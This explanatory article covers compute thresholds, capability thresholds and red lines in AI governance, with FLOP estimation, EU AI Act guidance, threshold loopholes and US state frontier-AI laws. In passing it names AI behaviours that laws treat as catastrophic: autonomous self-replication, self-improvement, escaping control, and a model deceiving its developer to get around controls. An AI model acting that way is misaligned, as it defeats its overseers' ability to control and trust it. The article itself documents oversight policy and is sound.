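# Compute thresholds and capability red lines in AI governance, and the proposals to agree on them by the end of 2026

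## What are compute thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines?

Compute thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines mark the point at which special rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) begin. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a legal duty, a review or a ban applies. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, that triggers predetermined safeguards or decisions once a model has it. A red line is an outright ban on a use of AI, an action by an AI system, or a step in building one. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign asked governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026. It gave examples but left the list to scientists and diplomats.

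### Why regulators want a line

Most AI models pose no danger to the public, and a regulator that demanded security audits and weapons tests for every student project would waste staff time and hinder harmless work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that duties should be proportionate to risk, and that thresholds are the usual legal way to achieve this. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, and American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A high threshold for AI would cover a very small group. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can train a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time), and they do so once or twice a year.

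The alternative is to wait for harm and then punish whoever caused it. This works well enough for many harms but fails when nobody can undo the damage. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that no fine or prison term can deter an outcome such as the irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". A line fixed in advance is a compromise between acting early and waiting for proof. It commits people to act on a warning sign, so its usefulness depends heavily on how good the sign is. The line is also somewhat arbitrary, because risk rises gradually and two nearly identical models can fall on opposite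 sides of it.

### Training compute and FLOP

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network. To train it, a developer feeds it text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make its predictions more accurate. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A shorter stage, post-training, then adapts the model to particular tasks, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

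Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications, used to train a model. Each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total is easily confused with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need some 53,000 such chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely work at full speed.

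10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 (sometimes written 1e26) is ten times as much, or one order of magnitude more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Both compute figures recur in law, the lower in the European Union's AI Act and the higher in an American executive order that has since been revoked.

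The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about seventeen months. Unless someone changes it, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today will soon cover much more ordinary models.

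Compute thresholds count operations because more training compute has tended to give more capable models, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase compute, data and the number of parameters together, the model's prediction error (its "loss") falls along a fairly smooth curve, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same fraction. Developers can therefore estimate the gain from a larger run before they pay for it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents in these laws, unlike those in physical laws, are not necessarily universal. A lower error also does not necessarily bring a new skill. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also let developers reach the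 same level with less compute, and many recent gains have come from post-training and from inference compute, the operations a finished model uses when it answers or acts.

### Measure, line and consequence

Any rule of this kind sets a measure, a limit, and a consequence for crossing that limit. The measure might be FLOP, a score on a test of hacking skill, or the number of users. The consequence might be a duty to report to a regulator, run tests, add safeguards, or stop. Rules that use the same number can therefore be very different, although people often argue about a threshold as if only the number mattered.

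Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold is a filter, the company must tell the regulator about Heron, test it for dangerous abilities and report the results. It may still finish the model, and it may sell it if the tests reveal nothing alarming. If the threshold is a ban, the company must stop training at 10^25 FLOP, a third of the way through the run, and cannot finish Heron. A licence requirement falls between the two, because the company may go past 10^25 FLOP but only after it has accepted oversight and received permission.

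If Heron is harmless, the filter has put its developer through some weeks of unnecessary testing and paperwork, while the ban has deprived it of the model. (Neither rule catches a dangerous model that stays under 10^25.) This difference is central to Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute only as an "initial filter". Compute is only loosely related to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk. Crossing a compute threshold should therefore trigger only light, reversible requirements, and regulators should reserve heavier ones for measures more closely tied to risk. Heim and Koessler do allow some precautions at the compute threshold, such as strong security for the model's weights, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

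Others want compute thresholds that can stop development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using them to trigger a pause. It argues that regulators can count operations and act on the count early, whereas capability tests are a poor main trigger because some of the risks are unknown. It acknowledges that new techniques would soon make any fixed number out of date, and proposes giving regulators the power to revise it quickly. Which side is right depends largely on whether one is more afraid of stopping a safe model or missing a dangerous one. Compute can't reliably show that a given model is dangerous, so a ban based on FLOP count makes sense mainly to people who trust capability tests even less, or who think missing a single dangerous model could cause irreversible harm.

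### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, rather than by a count of operations. The reasoning is that danger comes from a model's abilities, many of which can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help someone find new poisons. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use compute thresholds to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for further safety measures, up to and including a pause.

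Heron exceeded the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the company had to test it. The tests show that Heron can guide a person with little training through the hard steps of making a known pathogen. That ability is on the company's list, so its policy requires tighter security to prevent theft of the weights, and safeguards that block requests for this kind of help. If the company cannot put these in place, it does not release the model. Researchers call such promises "if-then commitments". Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

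Capabilities indicate danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but they are harder to measure. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test capabilities only once the model exists, and the effects on society appear only after release. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a rule cannot easily require careful handling of training data if developers don't learn that it applies to them until the model is in use.

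How much harm a model's abilities lead to also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what else they need, and how well society has prepared. Some industries limit risk directly. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per hour of flight. Koessler and colleagues would like AI developers to work back from a similar figure by deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk becomes too high. They concede that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything by themselves, which is why decisions rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

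### Red lines

A capability threshold lets the developer continue once safeguards are in place, while a red line prohibits continuing whatever the safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines partly to arms control, where the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management.

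In practice people use "red line" more loosely. The campaign's site lists company frameworks as early examples, including an OpenAI rule to halt further development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This rule is a capability threshold with a severe consequence rather than a strict red line, because the halt ends once the company has specified the safeguards.

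Red lines also differ in what they forbid, which affects who must obey them and when anyone can detect a breach.

Limits on how people use AI apply to people and institutions. The usual example is a rule that no state may let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A state would break this rule by giving the system that authority, however capable the system was. Such limits can be enforced like other rules on human conduct, mostly through penalties after a violation.

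Limits on model behaviour concern what the system itself does, whoever asked for it. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors list a ban on autonomous self-replication among their candidates. They use surveillance to distinguish such limits from limits on use. A law may forbid people to run certain kinds of video surveillance with AI, while a behavioural red line would require that an AI agent never spy through a webcam, even where spying would help it with a legitimate request. Punishing the user makes little sense when the agent breaks such a limit, so much of the burden falls on the developer, who may have to show before release that the system will stay within it.

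Limits on development forbid building certain systems. The most debated candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI with little or no human direction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists a version of this under behaviour, together with self-copying, but its wording covers the development of systems *capable* of replicating or greatly improving themselves without human authorisation. A company breaches a limit on development as soon as it builds a model that could copy itself, even if the model never does, whereas a pure limit on behaviour is breached only when a model actually copies itself.

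*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that when these governments prohibit anything in general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit uses and seldom capabilities. About half of the limits on use were in binding law, and about half named a way to detect a breach.

Limits on development are the hardest to word. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for AI that does AI research on its own. One former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters found them hard to draw. A vague line is hard to enforce, and a precise one tends to stop matching the danger that prompted it. "Self-improvement", read literally, could cover a routine optimisation in a compiler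 (the program that turns code into instructions for a chip), because that also makes AI software run better.

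## How is a model's training compute counted?

Developers can estimate training compute by working out how much arithmetic a model of a given size needs, or by multiplying the running time of their chips by the speed the chips reached. For a well-documented model, the two estimates can be within a fifth of each other, which is accurate enough for thresholds that are a factor of ten apart. Agreeing on what to include is harder, because a developer may also have spent compute on failed experiments, on generating artificial training data, or on an older model whose abilities it passed on to the new one.

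### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the network makes a prediction (the forward pass), and the chips then calculate how each parameter should change to improve that prediction (the backward pass). In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the reason: for every layer, the chips must calculate how the error depends on the layer's own parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can pass back to earlier layers. Two operations forward and four backward make six:

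training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, Meta published the figures that both methods require. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the total that the team reports.

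The formula is an approximation that leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the others in a passage. This work grows with the length of the passage. A benchmarking page from Nvidia lists 2.17 × 10^16 operations for the same model on one 8,192-token passage. That is about 9% more per token than the formula gives, probably because Nvidia includes attention. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula is adjusted to use the number of active parameters instead of the total.

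### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the data centre:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of the peak achieved

Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of their chips' peak speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

In its model card, Meta reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the 405B model, equivalent to about 78 days on 16,384 chips. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. The Llama team achieved 38–43% of this, or about 400 trillion a second in the main configuration. Multiplying 30.84 million hours by 3,600 seconds an hour and 400 trillion operations a second gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

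This is 17% above the first result. Some of the difference may be chip time that produced no useful training. The run had 466 interruptions during one 54-day period, and the team says only that effective training time was above 90%. If a tenth of the reported hours were idle, the hardware estimate would fall to 4.0 × 10^25, within about 5% of the first result.

However, the two results agree partly because Meta's figure of 400 trillion already depends on the first method. Engineers calculate the share of peak achieved by dividing an operation count by the chips' theoretical maximum. An outsider who knew only the chip hours, and assumed 30–50% of peak, would estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations. That range is wide, but all of it lies between 10^25 and 10^26.

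Guessing the wrong number format causes a larger error. The H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so this mistake alone can put an outsider's estimate off by a factor of two.

### What 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cost

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training at each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. He assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their 8-bit peak. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip hours and costs about $69 million, close to Heim and Koessler's $70 million. Clark then added 50% for bugs and hardware trouble, which gave $104 million for 10^26 FLOP and $10.4 million for 10^25.

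The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Meta's chips ran at half the speed Clark assumed because Meta used 16-bit numbers. At Meta's speed and Clark's hourly price, 10^26 FLOP would cost $139 million with no allowance for problems, and the chip time for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, still put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million, based on a cost study from June 2024.

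Clark thought the tenfold difference in price would matter more than lawmakers expected. Very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had planned.

### What belongs in the total

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training but does not fully list what that covers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply most of the detail. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must keep counting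 after release, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model.

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | Yes, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Yes, under the general rule, but not the training of separate models that grade the answers |
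| Earlier training of models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No, if they contributed only lessons for the staff |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The guidelines do not discuss a large training run that fails halfway. By their logic, its operations count if the developer resumes from a saved copy of the weights, but not if it starts again, because the staff may have learned from the failed run but it contributed nothing to the final model's weights.

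Synthetic data are text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find those 10. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish them from other public material. Taken literally, the exemption would let a developer reduce its compute total by publishing its own synthetic data.

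In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The Commission's guidelines do not name this method, but they include any compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so the adjustments clearly count. Generating the answers should probably count too, by analogy with discarded synthetic data, but the text leaves some room for argument. Generating answers could become a large part of the total as developers spend more on post-training.

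Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose Heron, the model from the earlier example, has 300 billion parameters and generates 10 trillion tokens of private text. The company uses this text to train Heron Mini, which has 20 billion parameters. Training Heron Mini takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, because generation needs only the forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter of Heron for each token. The total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so Heron Mini stays below the threshold. If the company also had to count the 3 × 10^25 FLOP it spent on training Heron, Heron Mini would be far above the threshold.

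A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is one test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission chose it after looking at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Here developers count only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so they leave out compute used to generate synthetic data. The model must also be able to produce language, or to turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions still doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

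Developers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B would fall within this margin. Near the threshold, however, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins and, if it is below the threshold, to keep monitoring their use of compute.

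### When another company modifies the model

Many companies train a finished model further for their own purposes. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission uses a proportion because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. With a fixed threshold, a modest change to a large model would count even when a thorough reworking of a small one did not.

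Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model without becoming its provider under this rule, although a new model trained with that much compute would be over the systemic-risk threshold. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a third of the legal threshold applies instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the one-third mark today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

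### Loopholes and proposed remedies

Five months before the Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos examined the AI Act and the American executive order for ways a developer could gain capability without a matching increase in counted compute. They found four and proposed a remedy for each.

The American order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could therefore stop a run just below 10^26 FLOP, continue training on general text, and call the rest fine-tuning. Counting every small adjustment would be impractical, since Hugging Face, a public library of models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15.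 Cutting the error by 2% takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. They use 2% because it is about twice the normal statistical variation, and so the smallest improvement one can detect with confidence. The Commission's figure for outside modifiers is a third of the original compute, which would cut the error by about 4% under the same scaling law.

Fine-tuning can still change a model a lot with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute.

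Reusing models creates a larger loophole. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model distilled from it that stays below the threshold. One proposed remedy applies the rules to every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. The other lowers the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU, because reuse can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. The Commission later took the opposite approach and excluded the teacher's training compute from the student's total.

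A tenfold saving in compute is near the upper end of the evidence. In one comparison of language models that the paper reproduces, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Some of the tenfold results come from experiments on reinforcement learning agents. A uniform tenfold cut would therefore be too strict for many students. Tying the student's status to its teacher avoids this, but it works only if regulators can find out about models that companies don't release.

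A developer can also enlarge a finished model by adding untrained parameters and then training the result. In experiments, mostly on small and old models, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious. Under the Commission's rule on reused weights, the original model's training compute now counts toward the total, but the total isn't adjusted for the efficiency gained.

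The last loophole Pistillo and Villalobos describe is using more inference compute, which lets a model work longer on each request, instead of training it more. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that this substitution can go further in mathematics and programming. They propose converting the extra inference compute into its training equivalent, so that a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but uses a thousand times the usual compute per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The Commission's guidelines count inference only when it produces training material. Pistillo and Villalobos expect cost to limit this loophole, because every answer becomes more expensive, but they admit that monitoring it across hundreds of smaller models would be difficult.

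These remedies would make a simple measure much more complicated. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the conversion rates come from experiments that weren't designed for this purpose. New techniques would also soon change the rates. A rule requiring developers to count all the training behind the weights they reuse is easier to defend in law than a fixed discount for each technique.

### Estimating compute that a developer keeps secret

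When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. If the number of parameters and the amount of training data are known, Epoch AI uses them to calculate the number of operations, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its public database of models. Otherwise it works from the type and number of chips and the length of the run, and fills gaps with typical values for the year and the company.

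If even those details are missing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores. For each of many tests, it plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question. In a study of Chinese models, Epoch AI used this approach for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called the results more speculative than most of its other estimates. A developer with unusually good algorithms will appear to have used more compute than it did, so Epoch AI tries to compare models of similar efficiency. It also warns researchers against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

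Epoch AI gives each entry a 90% confidence interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for entries labeled "confident", a factor of 10 for "likely" and a factor of about 31 for "speculative". The entry for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run, is speculative. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an interval from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, so it cannot show whether a model crossed the European threshold or the American one.

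Epoch AI also counts compute differently from the Commission. It includes the pre-training of any base model but records fine-tuning separately, so even a precise entry in its database may differ from the legal total. Epoch AI also notes that its projections of how many models will exceed a given threshold will increasingly undercount as the threshold falls further behind the frontier, because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly.

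## Which laws use compute thresholds, and what happens to a model that crosses one?

As of early December 2026, laws in the European Union, California and South Korea apply compute thresholds to AI models. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in the other two. New York and Illinois will start to apply the 10^26 threshold in January 2027. A developer whose model crosses a threshold takes on duties, mainly to assess the model for severe risks, publish what it finds and report dangerous incidents. None of these laws makes the developer stop training the model, or keep it off the market, merely because it crossed the threshold. Heron, the example model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would come under these rules only in the European Union.

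### The first American thresholds

President Joe Biden introduced the 10^26 figure in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about its plans, its measures to protect the weights from theft, and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Such models are usually much smaller than language models but might help someone design a pathogen.

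The order also required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal networking and could perform 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of its peak. Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that researchers were learning to spread one training run over several sites, so a developer that did this might never own a cluster large enough to report.

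President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A few days earlier, the Commerce Department had published the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that also used 10^26. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model above that line to most countries, unless the weights were already public. This rule came closer than any other American rule to using a compute count as a barrier, but it would have restricted only where the weights could go, not whether a company could train the model. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, days before companies had to comply.

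California tried to go further with SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Because a new model had to meet both conditions, the compute threshold would in effect have risen as computing became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the bill would have covered new models only from about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

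The final text of California's *SB 1047* would have required developers of covered models to be able to shut them down completely, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue developers and created a Board of Frontier Models. The penalty for a violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

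Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He then convened the experts who wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A California State Assembly (2025) analysis describes SB 53, the law now in force, as an attempt to carry out their recommendations. SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised but dropped the ban on release, so he probably vetoed the earlier bill more for the severity of its consequences than for its use of compute as the measure.

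### The European Union and South Korea

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold therefore has to show that it is an exception, without the Commission first having to prove that it is powerful.

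Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The two weeks may start before training does, since developers are supposed to estimate compute before a large run. With its notification, Heron's developer could send arguments that Heron's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, Heron stays classified as a model with systemic risk.

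The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a large impact on the market, which counts towards designation. This power partly closes the distillation loophole. Heron Mini, the smaller model trained on Heron's outputs, stays under the threshold because the compute used to train Heron does not count, but the Commission could designate it if tests showed that it was nearly as capable as Heron. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

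The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. This is much faster than passing a new law, which matters because the largest training runs keep growing.

Developers of all general-purpose models, for which the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as an indicator, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also:

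- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine in the first four months was unlikely, because the Commission has to gather evidence, send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding.

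The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *The National Law Review*, it postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties depend on a system's purpose, not its training compute. The Commission's original proposal for the package did not amend Articles 51 or 52.

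South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree uses the American figure of 10^26 operations to determine which developers must identify and reduce risks throughout their AI systems' lives. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### California, New York and Illinois

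California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with additional obligations, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

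Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

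Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

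In the framework, the company must explain how it sets capability thresholds for these risks and what it does when a model reaches one. SB 53's compute threshold therefore determines which companies must write their own capability thresholds, for which the state sets no minimum. A company can pay up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the law has no separate penalty for choosing lenient thresholds.

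A $1 million fine is about 1% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, although a company can commit more than one violation. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that trains a huge model while earning less than $500 million has duties under the law but does not face this penalty.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Unlike the European Commission, the department cannot change the compute threshold, and changing it would require the legislature to pass a new law.

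The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue tests and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment weakened the legislature's first version. It replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

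New York still requires more than California in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and it must help pay for the office that supervises it. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the office cannot reject a model as unsafe. A company that fails to file is fined $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a firm with half a billion dollars in revenue. The office can write further rules on reporting, so the duties may grow without a new statute.

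Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It has the same tests, the 72-hour deadline and New York's maximum penalties. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027. From January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year and publish a safety framework. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

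The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the company, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and how well its internal controls work, but does not judge whether a model is safe. A company could pass the audit with a dangerous model if its framework permitted the release. However, the audit makes it harder for a company to publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it.

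*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares enacted laws with failed bills up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state proposals had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this outcome, arguing that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

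### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means blocking them or replacing them with a federal law. Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies 50 different sets of rules, but many earlier proposals would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strip one such provision from a budget bill in the summer of 2025, and another attempt failed that December when House leaders left it out of the defence bill, as Axios reported in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

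Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state laws obstructing a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework by the end of the year, the law firm Proskauer reported.

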